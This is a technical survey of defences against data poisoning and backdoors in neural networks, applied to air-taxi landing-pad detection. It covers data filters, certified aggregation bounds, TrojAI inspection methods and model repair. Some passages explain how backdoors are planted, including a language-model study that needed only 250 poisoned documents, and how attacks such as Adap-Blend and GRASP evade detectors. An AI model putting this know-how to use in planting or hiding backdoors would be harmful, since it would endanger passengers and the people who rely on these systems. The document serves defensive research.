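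K-means always produces two groups, even when all the data is clean, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The quickest test is to compare their sizes. Clean classes often split roughly in half, but some split 70 to 30, which is too close to the 71 to 29 split of a traffic-sign class with 30% poison for size to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues used a slower test, in which they trained a new network without one of the groups and used it to classify the removed images. Clean images mostly got the label they already had, while poisoned ones tended to get the label of the class they came from. This test gave the right answer in all ten classes they examined.

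Later work found conditions in which the method fails. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the two kinds of image do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets looked more suspicious on one of the method's scores than sets that contained backdoor images.

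### What newer filters achieve

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 trusted images per class. For each suspect image, the software finds the blend of trusted images from the same class whose features best match it, and subtracts that blend. A large remainder is weak evidence of poisoning by itself, since an unusual scene also produces one, so the software looks for a shift that many images in a class share. If one class's shift is far stronger than those of other classes, the software deletes the images that lie furthest in the direction of that shift.

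Han and colleagues assume the developer has already confirmed a few poisoned images. Their filter, SAGE, uses a network trained on a separate public dataset to compare each suspect image with 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones, and deletes the image if its similarity-weighted score indicates poison. It checks 50,000 images in four minutes. A developer with two confirmed poisoned images already knows it is under attack, so the filter is more useful for removing the remaining poisoned images than for detecting an attack in the first place.

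In the table, the SAGE figures come from Han and colleagues, and all the others come from Yang and colleagues. The two groups used different attacks, so SAGE's results are not directly comparable with the rest. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes.

| Filter | Test | Poisoned share of dataset | Poison found | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD (2025) | CIFAR-10, 12 attacks | 1–5% | 74.1% | 19.9% |
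| FLARE (2025) | CIFAR-10, 12 attacks | 1–5% | 41.3% | 10.3% |
| AGPD (2025) | CIFAR-10, 12 attacks | 1–5% | 71.2% | 4.1% |
| SAM-Beatrix (2026) | CIFAR-10, 12 attacks | 1–5% | 83.2% | 5.0% |
| SCR (2026) | CIFAR-10, 12 attacks | 1–5% | 99.7% | 2.0% |
| SCR (2026) | Tiny ImageNet, 9 attacks | 0.2–5% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| SAGE (2026) | CIFAR-10, 3 attacks with correct labels | 1% | 96–100% | 0.6–1.0% |
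| SAGE (2026) | Tiny ImageNet, 1 attack with correct labels | 0.25% | 50.4% | 0.06% |

The averages don't show that, on CIFAR-10, FLARE and AGPD each found none of the poison in at least one attack, and PSBD found 0.2% in its worst case. SCR never found less than 98%. After Yang and colleagues deleted the flagged images and retrained, the average attack success rate was below 1%. On unpoisoned data, SCR deleted nothing.

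A filter that removes few clean images overall can still remove a large share of one class. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in each of 100 classes, SCR removed 0.43% of clean images, or about 210. If they all came from the attacked class, that class lost about two-fifths of its genuine images. Accuracy on the attacked class after retraining was 86.3%, close to the 87.0% of a network trained on the original clean data, but a class average does not show which kinds of scene were lost.

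With its default settings, SCR also could never flag anything in a dataset that sorts landing pads only into safe and unsafe. To find a suspicious class, it measures how far each class's shift lies from the median of all classes, divides by the typical distance from the median, and flags scores above 10. With only two classes, both are equally far from the median, so neither can score above 1. When this step was skipped, the filter deleted between 47% and 63% of clean images, so skipping it is not a solution.

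Other filters measure how easily the network learns each image. Networks usually learn poisoned images faster, so the training error on those images is low. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) finds that some clean images have a similarly low error, and that no fixed cut-off precisely separates clean images from poisoned ones.

### How few poisoned examples an attacker needs

A small share of poisoned data is hard to filter out, and research on language models suggests that it can be enough for an attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained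 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

This does not show that 250 images are enough to poison any landing-pad detector. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors, all in text. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that language models normally receive afterwards, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Image networks also learn differently, often going through the same pictures many times (200 times in some of Han and colleagues' tests).

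Image experiments show that a small number of poisoned images can be enough for an attack to succeed in a dataset of a given size. One attack in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests used 50 poisoned images out of 50,000, and they included only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time. They did not vary the amount of clean data, so this result does not show whether 50 would still be enough among five million.

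If the number of poisoned images an attack needs stayed constant as the dataset grew, collecting more data would make the poison harder to find. Fifty poisoned images are 1% of a class of 5,000 but 0.01% of a class of 500,000, and at the lower percentage Tran and colleagues' proof would require ten times as much separation. Until someone runs the experiment on images, a maker would do better to count how many images each supplier could alter than to rely on a low percentage. For example, a firm that supplies 1% of a dataset of 300,000 images could alter 3,000 of them.

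### Poison that passes the filters

Both of the 2018 filters work best when an image's appearance and label disagree, which isn't the case for correctly labelled poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter on 100 poisoned images hidden among 800. Although the filter was given the class to search and could flag 135 images, it found none of the poison in most tests.

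Newer filters do better, but not always well enough. In tests by Han and colleagues on four backdoor attacks that use correctly labelled poison, SAGE cut the attack success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. FLARE cut them to about 10% or less, but deleted so much data that the retrained network was only 46% to 55% accurate on clean images. Yang and colleagues report that SCR found more than 99.9% of the correctly labelled poison in a different set of four attacks on CIFAR-10.

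An attacker who knows the filter can also design poison to avoid it. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around activation clustering. By 2023, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues cited attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that succeed by preventing poisoned and clean images from separating inside the network. One such attack, Adap-Blend, adds the trigger to some images without changing their labels, so the trigger does not always appear with a wrong label. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, FLARE found 0.2% of this poison, PSBD 9.6% and SCR 99.8%. Adap-Blend's designers made it to evade older filters, but Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker might target SAGE by making poisoned images resemble the verified clean ones.

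Position labels cause a more basic problem. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SCR all compare images that share a label, but when the label is a position, almost every image has a different one. A developer could group images by height and distance from the pad, but if a poisoned image's label is wrong by only a few metres, the image might fall in the same group as its clean neighbours and have almost the same features. The tests described here all used classifiers, so they provide no detection rates for position labels.

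The maker can, however, check position labels against measurements. If surveyors have measured the pad's coordinates and the camera aircraft has logged its position and orientation, the maker can calculate the pixel where the pad should appear. With the camera and height from the earlier examples, a label that is wrong by five metres is about 109 pixels from that point. An error of half a metre is only 11 pixels and could be indistinguishable from the effect of errors in the flight log. This check would not find a trigger in a correctly labelled image.

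### Rare flight conditions

A filter that removes outliers can also remove the scenes that a landing system most needs to learn. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to another picture made the network more likely to label it "cat". Some triggers exist without any tampering, as in ImageNet, where adding a tennis ball to a picture can be enough to make a network label it "tennis ball".

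Khaddaj and colleagues propose treating the strongest feature in the dataset as the trigger and removing the images that contain it. In landing data, the strongest feature might be the painted H on a helipad.

Snow on the pad, low sun and heavy rain at night are real but uncommon conditions. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 clean images, 50 of them with snow, and a filter wrongly removes 2% of the clean images. If it removed them at random, about one snow image would be lost. If it tended to remove unusual images, all 50 could be lost, and the reported loss would still be 2%.

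Uneven data also weakens the filters. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, made nine of the ten classes in a set of handwritten digits rarer than the tenth. Activation clustering found 61.8% of the poison when the common class was twice as large as each of the others, 31.5% when it was 100 times as large, and only 0.1% when it was 200 times as large. A newer filter, SCALE-UP, found all the poison at 100 times but also flagged 84.3% of the clean images. Backdoors were also easier to plant in uneven data.

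Lin and colleagues' own filter adds random noise to one image at a time and measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change, without using class statistics. A trigger tends to hold the prediction steady, so an unusually small change is suspicious. The filter still requires a network that outputs class probabilities.

A trusted set that covers the rare conditions would help other filters recognise them. When Han and colleagues chose clean examples without balancing the classes, SAGE deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with a few hundred when they balanced the classes. Good coverage can require many images, though. If a filter needed 30 trusted images for each of ten kinds of weather and light at each of 20 vertiports, the set would contain 6,000 images, more than some research datasets.

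The maker can also set flagged images aside instead of deleting them all, check their provenance, and send its own crew to photograph the same conditions again. Counting the images of each condition before and after filtering would show which conditions the crew needs to rephotograph.

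## Training methods that limit what poisoned data can do

Even a good filter can leave some poisoned images in the training data. Several training methods limit how much a few of these images can change the result. Some offer a provable bound that holds whatever the trigger looks like. To use it, the maker has to estimate how many images an attacker could have changed, and for realistic pictures the bounds published so far cover only a small number of changed images.

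### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training images into *k* parts, trains a separate network on each part, and has the networks vote on each new image. It assigns each training image to a part by summing the image's pixel values, dividing by *k* and using the remainder. Because this rule ignores all other images, inserting an image changes only one part. If the developer assigned images to the parts in rotation instead, one extra image near the start would move all the later ones into different parts.

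One inserted or deleted image can therefore change only one network and one vote. At worst, the winner loses that vote to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the answer stays the same for up to

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

inserted or deleted images, where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 50 networks vote 41 to 9 that a landing pad is safe. The gap is 32, so the answer withstands 16 changes. Sixteen changes could produce a 25–25 tie, however. If the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, the developer must subtract one from the gap first, and the bound drops to 15.

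An altered image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because its new pixel values may move it to a different part of the training data. Sixteen changes therefore cover only eight altered images. Ahmari and colleagues put their chessboard on about 900 training images, or 1,800 changes. Even a unanimous vote of *k* networks withstands only *k*/2 changes, so the maker would need 3,600 networks, more than the roughly 3,000 images in the training set.

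*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the bound also applies to backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on networks trained on clean data. Within the bound, the networks produce the same output for a triggered image as they would have after clean training. That output may be wrong if a chessboard on the pad would also cause errors in clean networks.

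The developer can calculate the bound even if the data is already poisoned. If the vote is 41 to 9 and the attacker made no more than 15 changes, clean training would have produced the same answer. But an attacker who made thousands of changes could have corrupted all 50 networks. The networks might then vote 50 to 0 for the wrong answer, and the formula would give the highest possible bound, 25.

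The method reduces accuracy because each network learns from only a small share of the images. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The fourth column shows how many inserted or deleted images the method can withstand while still provably classifying at least half of the test images correctly. The last column gives the total training time for all the networks on one graphics processor.

| Training images | Networks | Clean accuracy | Changes withstood | Training time |
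|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |

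Using more networks raises the highest possible bound but can lower the bound achieved. With 100 networks instead of 50, the traffic-sign networks made so many mistakes that their votes scattered and the gaps shrank. The problem would be worst for rare flight conditions. If the dataset had only 50 snow images, each of 50 networks would train on just one on average.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs *n* examples to get an image right, a dataset of *N* can withstand roughly *N*/*n* poisoned ones. For a landing pad that takes 300 examples to learn, a dataset of 3,000 would withstand on the order of ten poisoned images. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible result, provided that it uses the most efficient learner, so a better voting scheme may not help much.

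### From votes to positions

Networks that estimate a position rarely agree exactly, so they can't vote in the same way. Averaging their estimates would be unsafe, because a single corrupted network among 51 could move the average by 10 metres if its own estimate moved by 510. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, use the median instead. They divide the data as before, train an odd number *T* of models, sort the outputs and take the middle one. If *m* outputs are at or below a chosen limit, the median stays at or below it for up to

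$$R = m - \left\lceil \frac{T}{2} \right\rceil$$

inserted or deleted training examples, where these brackets mean rounding up. For a lower limit, the developer counts the outputs at or above it, and the smaller of the two results applies.

Suppose 51 networks estimate how far a landing pad lies to the right of the aircraft, and the guidance software can accept any value from one to four metres. If 47 estimates are at most four metres, the upper limit withstands changes to 47 − 26 = 21 estimates. If 44 are at least one metre, the lower limit withstands 18, so the bound for the whole range is 18. The developer can repeat the calculation for the forward distance and use the smaller result as the bound for both distances.

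In flight, the true position is unknown, but the software can use the same formula to calculate a margin of error. With ten changes, the median of 51 estimates must stay between the 16th and the 36th in sorted order. If those two estimates are 20 centimetres apart, ten changes can move the median by at most 20 centimetres, which hardly matters. If they are five metres apart, the bound is too wide to be useful for a landing, even though the median itself might be accurate.

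Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on tables of numbers, such as house prices and weather records, not on images. For one set of about 2,600 house sales, they proved that half of the test predictions would stay within 15% of the true price even if up to 1% of the training data, or about 26 sales, were corrupted. They reached this figure by using each training example in several models, an idea from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), and by checking whether deleting a single example was really enough to spoil a model's prediction.

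### Random samples, noise and privacy

Randomised smoothing also uses many networks, but gives each one a randomly changed version of the training data. In the simplest variant, called bagging, each network learns from a random sample. If ten of 3,000 images are poisoned and each network draws 100, the share of networks that see no poison is about

$$\left(1-\frac{10}{3000}\right)^{100} \approx 72\%$$

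With 900 poisoned images, practically every network would be trained on some of them. The developer can also add random noise to the pixels, which masks faint alterations but makes the images harder to learn from.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines sampling and noise. In a test on handwritten ones and sevens with 2% of the training images poisoned, the model was provably correct on more than 45% of the test images, even with a trigger present. An earlier method that added noise without sampling gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. The 45% is a worst-case minimum, but guessing between the two digits would be right about half the time.

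The guarantee also covers only faint triggers. Rose and Oprea limited the change to each image to 1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white reaches this limit. A 5×5 chessboard that turned 12 black pixels white would measure about 3.5. The method also takes a lot of computation, using 10,000 networks for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

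Differential privacy comes from research on protecting personal data. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from learning much about one person's record from the trained model, and for the same reason one poisoned record cannot change the model much. Developers usually achieve it by adding randomness to the training steps. If two datasets *A* and *B* differ in one example, the definition requires

$$P(M(A)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(B)\in S)+\delta$$

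for every set of outcomes *S*, where *M* is the randomised training procedure and *ε* and *δ* are small numbers that the developer chooses.

With *δ* = 0, the factor for *m* changed examples is *e*^(*mε*). Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and clean training has a 1% chance of producing a network that accepts a particular unsafe pad. After ten changes, the chance is at most 2.7%. After 50, the formula gives 148%, so it no longer limits the chance. According to Rose and Oprea, early work used differential privacy to guarantee only overall accuracy, and later work extended the guarantee to individual inputs.

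### Fewer networks, narrower guarantees

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that one bad image could change any network's vote, although most networks can withstand more. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many wrong labels each network can withstand. In one CIFAR-10 test, the median bound was 219 wrong labels with ten networks, compared with 173 when they split the same data among 1,000 networks. With a single network trained on all the data, they could guarantee some answers with up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the dataset.

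The main advance is that the method needs less computation. In 2020, Levine and Feizi had already reached a median tolerance of 392 wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 networks and 89.0% clean accuracy, although they used a different kind of classifier. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, a mathematical idealisation, and approximate for real ones. Both results also require every image to be genuine, because all the networks share features learned without labels from the full set of images. They would therefore cover wrong labels from a dishonest labelling firm, but not images altered to include a chessboard.

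*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses a single training run. After each step, it calculates the lowest and highest value that every weight could have reached if an attacker had changed a given number of examples. It then uses the final ranges to calculate a range for each output. This usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. For wrong labels on handwritten digits, it took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours for Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 networks. However, Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees in every test.

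None of these experiments used images of runways or landing pads. The closest test, by Sosnin and colleagues, used a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. They retrained only its final layers, on one video with difficult lighting, and assumed that an attacker could slightly shift some of the steering labels but not alter the images. The guaranteed limit on the error loosened as the number of shifted labels grew, and it was highly sensitive to the size of each shift. In a separate test on eye scans, the guaranteed accuracy fell below 50% when a trigger could change each pixel by up to 0.009, even with no poison in the training data.

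Exact calculations remain limited to tiny models. For a model with ten weights and 128 training points, Sosnin and colleagues' exact method gave weight ranges about 22 times narrower than the fast one, but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses all of training and testing as one optimisation problem and finds the worst possible attack. The method was demonstrated on small linear models, and the result holds only for one random starting point and one order of the data.

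### What a bound is worth in flight

Each bound applies to only one image. A 30-second descent at ten frames a second produces 300 votes, each with its own gap, and the gap may be smallest in rain or low sun. The medians in the table don't show how low the bound falls on the weaker half of the images. Running 50 networks on every frame would also require 500 network runs a second on the aircraft's computer.

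The proof for Deep Partition Aggregation requires each network to depend only on its own part of the data. Someone who tampered with the training code could add the same trigger to every part, and the vote count would not reveal it. The proof also does not cover tampering after training, such as when an engineer converts the networks for the flight computer.

A shared pre-trained network breaks the same requirement. If all 50 networks started from the same downloaded copy of VGG16, as in the landing-pad experiment, a backdoor in that copy could reach all of them. Training from scratch removes this risk but reduces accuracy. With 50 networks on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 70.2% accuracy when training from scratch and 90.9% with shared features learned from all the images. A maker could learn the shared features from images its own crews collected, if it has enough of them.

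Filtering the data first could leave few enough poisoned images for a bound to cover. A filter that found 99% of 900 triggered images would leave nine. But filters such as spectral signatures compare images with one another, so one inserted image could change which clean images the filter deletes from several parts of the training set. To preserve the guarantee, the developer would have to filter each part separately, and with 3,000 images split among 50 networks, each part has only 60 images.

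The maker could get more protection from the method by splitting the data by supplier. If a dishonest supplier altered all 3,000 of its images in a dataset of 300,000, that would count as 6,000 changes, and withstanding them would take at least 12,000 networks with 25 images each. But the proof works with any fixed rule for assigning data to parts, so the maker could use the images' digital signatures to put everything from one supplier into the same part. That supplier could then change only one vote, however many images it altered. With five suppliers and a unanimous vote, two dishonest ones could not change the answer.

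Splitting by survey flight would also limit the spread of a pattern that someone laid beside a pad for a day. Otherwise, the pattern might appear in hundreds of video frames across all the parts. Levine and Feizi did not test splits by supplier or flight, and each network would learn only from the pads and weather photographed by its own supplier or on its own flights.

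## Inspecting and repairing a trained model

The maker has to examine the finished network to find a backdoor that the provable bounds do not cover, such as one that came with a downloaded network. Inspection works on purchased models whose training nobody can check, but the inspector has to look for a trigger without knowing its shape, size or colour.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The 3/*n* limit for flight hours applies to test landings too. If a landing system fails on a fraction *p* of its landings, the chance that *N* random test landings all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the limit:

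$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 300,000 test landings without a failure, the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000. This holds only if the test landings are a random sample of the landings the aircraft will make in service. A test programme can come close to that for weather and light by covering enough sites and seasons. But an attacker does not choose landings at random. If the trigger never appears during the tests, the backdoor causes no failures in them, and the network could still fail on every landing where the trigger is present.

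Placing random patterns on the test pads would do little to reveal a backdoor. A 5×5 grid of black and white squares has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible arrangements. Testers who tried a random one on each landing would need about that many landings on average to hit a particular arrangement, even if they already knew its size, colours and position. Many backdoors also respond to patterns that resemble the trigger, which improves the odds. This also lets testers search for the trigger instead of guessing, because a computer can measure which small changes to an image bring the network closer to a wrong output.

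### Reconstructing the trigger

Most of the evidence on inspection comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted inspection software, and evaluators ran it on clean and backdoored models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results.

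Many of the teams built on Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that works backwards from the wrong answer to the trigger. The inspector takes some clean images and picks a class *t*. The computer then looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign all the images to that class, by solving

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here *x* is a clean image, Δ is a pattern of colours, *m* is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is small when the network *f* outputs *t*, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. *λ* sets the balance between them. The computer starts with an arbitrary mask and pattern and adjusts both in small steps that reduce the total.

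The inspector repeats this for every class and compares the masks. Making a network classify a picture of a crane as a landing pad normally takes a large change to the picture, but a small change is enough if a backdoor targets the landing pad class. If one class needs a far smaller mask than the others, the network is suspect, and the recovered patch shows roughly what the trigger looks like. With only two classes, such as safe and unsafe pads, there are too few masks to tell which is unusual.

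Searching every class takes a long time. K-Arm, a later method from TrojAI, mostly searches the classes whose masks are small or shrinking fast, and occasionally returns to the others in case one of them is the backdoor's target. Reese and colleagues report that this cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and a similar method.

Object detectors make the search much larger, because the attacker can choose which kind of object to attack, what the detector should report instead and where to put the trigger. Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours per detector in a TrojAI test that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, built for object detectors, takes a few hundred seconds. It uses a few clean images to select the pairs of classes an attacker is most likely to have linked. For each pair, it places a trial patch near the objects and adjusts it to change the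 detector's output, concentrating on the boxes that respond most. It also restricts the patch to polygons, since an attacker can attach a patch to a real object but cannot easily recolour a whole scene.

The last step is to decide whether the recovered patch is a trigger. Even clean detectors have weaknesses, and the search can often find a patch that fools one more than half the time. Patches recovered from tampered detectors often work only 50% to 70% of the time, because the search doesn't reproduce the trigger exactly. ODSCAN therefore also uses the detector's confidence in each false answer. A weak backdoor could still be hard to distinguish from a clean detector's weakness. For example, the landing-pad backdoor of Ahmari and colleagues worked on at most 27% of triggered images.

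A TrojAI team at Indiana University Bloomington studied what makes backdoors detectable. One factor is how closely an input must match the trigger. When a looser match is enough, more inputs activate the backdoor, and the tampered network differs more from a clean one. This should help an air taxi maker detect a backdoor with a painted trigger, which has to work from many heights and in changing light. An attacker can also interfere with the search for the trigger. TrojAI researchers developed an attack called GRASP that changes how the network responds near the trigger, so that a search using small adjustments no longer moves towards it.

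### Classifiers that read the weights

Another approach is to examine the weights without running the network. The inspector collects many networks, half of them with known backdoors, and calculates statistics for each layer's weights, such as the largest value, the average and the spread. A much simpler model then learns which statistics indicate tampering and can check a new network quickly, without any images.

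In some networks, a single layer gives the backdoor away. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger can turn any image into class *t*, that class has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, and its row tends to accumulate positive weights. A team at the University of California San Diego added up each row and applied Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier:

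$$Q=\frac{\text{largest}-\text{second largest}}{\text{largest}-\text{smallest}}$$

If the rows add up to 4, 5, 5, 6 and 12, *Q* is 6/8, or 0.75, and the last class stands out. With two classes, *Q* is always 1 and is no use to the inspector. A network that outputs a position has no classes to compare.

The order of the neurons also makes weights hard to compare across networks. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes where the weights appear in the file but not the network's outputs. Two networks trained from different random starting points may therefore store the same behaviour in different places. One TrojAI method sorts the weights by size before comparing them. On networks trained from scratch to recognise traffic signs, sorting raised the method's score from 0.44 to 0.90.

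The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the inspection software rates a random tampered network as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. For one group of networks that started from the same pre-trained model, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, probably because their neurons were still in matching positions and sorting discarded that information. A maker that builds its networks on VGG16, as Ahmari and colleagues did, would probably do better without sorting.

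Building the reference collection takes a lot of computing. Simple TrojAI image networks took 5 to 10 hours each to train on one high-end graphics processor, so a collection of 250 would take 1,250 to 2,500 hours. The maker would have to plant backdoors in half of them and guess which kinds an attacker might use. Backdoors are also harder to find in larger networks, because the changes can be spread over more weights.

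### Internal activations and natural triggers

An inspector can also feed images to the network and record how strongly each neuron responds. One TrojAI team looked for neurons that respond together and found that tampered networks tended to have shortcuts linking early layers directly to late ones. Another approach measures how much each part of the input contributes to the answer, since a trigger should contribute a very large share for its size. This approach reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on networks that detect malicious PDF files, but Reese and colleagues warn that it may not suit object detectors, where triggers usually don't stand out this way.

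Activations can also help with false alarms. Trigger reconstruction can mistake a natural trigger for a planted one. Natural triggers, such as the tennis ball in ImageNet, arise without tampering.

Ex-Ray, a method from Purdue University, compares a suspected trigger with the normal difference between two classes. Suppose a recovered patch makes a network classify unsafe pads as safe. Ex-Ray finds the smallest group of neurons whose activations, when swapped between safe and unsafe pads, reverse both classifications. It then finds the neurons that distinguish unsafe pads with the patch from unsafe pads without it. If the two groups largely overlap, the patch only imitates a normal feature of safe pads, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural rather than as a backdoor. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

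A natural trigger is still a danger to an aircraft. If a white H on a flat roof can make the network report a landing pad, passengers are at risk whether or not an attacker planted that response. The maker should correct the fault either way, although only a planted trigger calls for a search for the attacker.

### Results on object detectors and unfamiliar models

TrojAI held two rounds on object detectors, the kind of network that Bansal and colleagues' system uses to find the helipad. The August 2022 round used two network designs and a single dataset, and the February 2023 round used a wider range of both. The table shows AUC values from Reese and colleagues, with a dash where they give no result for that method.

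| Inspection method | August 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Classifier on selected weights | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on weight statistics | – | 0.75 |
| Classifier on weight histograms | 0.88 | – |
| Analysis of which classes the detector confuses | – | 0.76 |

Trigger reconstruction performed almost as well in the harder second round, but the classifier that used selected weights dropped to chance. A maker that inspects many versions of one detector is in a situation closer to the first round, while one that buys detectors from several suppliers is closer to the second.

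Unfamiliar triggers were less of a problem for detection in a small controlled test. A team trained 400 simple networks on pictures of clothing, using either a chessboard or a watermark as the trigger. A weight classifier trained on networks with one trigger detected networks with the other, with an AUC of up to 0.99. But the networks had only three to five layers and shared the same task.

The evaluators ran software from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two, and much of it did poorly. One team's software did well in its own round but badly in the rounds before and after. Another team's later submissions worked better across rounds, so experience with more kinds of model helped. The rounds differed in more than their triggers, so the test does not show how much of the drop in performance came from unfamiliar triggers.

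Several conditions that made inspection harder also apply to landing systems. In the February 2023 round, the inspection software was correct for 73% of detectors with fewer than six classes and 83% of those with more. A September 2022 round on image classifiers showed a similar gap for networks with fewer than 15 classes. A landing system may need only a few classes, such as pads, people and vehicles. The software in the September 2022 round was also more than 20% less accurate on tampered models triggered only by patches, not by colour filters applied to the whole image. An attacker can paint a patch on a vertiport but would have to tamper with the camera to apply a filter.

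ODSCAN correctly judged whether a detector had been tampered with in 94% of 594 cases, 290 of which involved tampering, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classifiers. Suppose it misjudges 6% of both clean and backdoored detectors, and that one detector in 100 has a backdoor. Among 1,000 detectors, it would catch about nine of the ten backdoored ones and wrongly flag 59 clean ones, so only about one in seven flagged detectors would have a backdoor. A detector that passes would have about a 1 in 1,550 chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 in 100. That reduction is useful, but not nearly enough on its own for a component whose failure could be catastrophic.

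Combining methods can help, and Reese and colleagues found that combinations of software from several teams outperformed those from a single team. A maker could run a fast weight check on every version and reserve trigger reconstruction for those it intends to fly. However, TrojAI's image rounds covered classifiers and object detectors, not networks that output the aircraft's position. For those networks, the inspector has no list of wrong classes to work through. The inspector could instead search for patches that shift the position estimate by five metres, one for each of eight directions, and compare their sizes with those for a network known to be clean.

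### Repair by pruning, fine-tuning and distillation

If inspection finds a backdoor, the maker can discard the network or try to repair it. Pruning removes neurons that seem unnecessary. The engineer runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons by how strongly they respond, and deletes the least active ones until accuracy on clean images starts to fall. This works if the backdoor uses neurons that respond only to the trigger. An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that the backdoor relies on neurons the network also uses for clean images.

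Fine-tuning continues training on clean images. On its own, it may leave the backdoor largely intact, because neurons that don't respond to clean images receive little or no correction. Engineers therefore often prune the model before fine-tuning it. In the best cases, this combination reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.4%.

In distillation, a new or partly retrained network (the student) learns to imitate another network (the teacher) on clean images. Even if the teacher has a backdoor, the student is less likely to learn it because the clean images don't contain the trigger. One version needed only 5% of the clean training data. Distillation can also serve as a test, because a large difference between the student and the original network suggests that the original has behavior that did not appear on the clean images.

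Selective Amnesia, another method from TrojAI, is meant to remove a backdoor by retraining the network in two stages. The engineer first trains it on clean images with random labels, which destroys both its normal skill and the backdoor. The engineer then restores the skill by training it on a small set of correctly labelled images. These images do not contain the trigger, so the backdoor should not return.

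A repair is easier if the inspector has reconstructed the trigger. The engineer can add the trigger to clean images, keep the correct labels and train the network to ignore it. On language models, where the trigger is a phrase, this kind of repair cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. It may not remove a second trigger, and some TrojAI models had several.

TrojAI scored repairs by fidelity, which combines the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) with the clean accuracy that remains:

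$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

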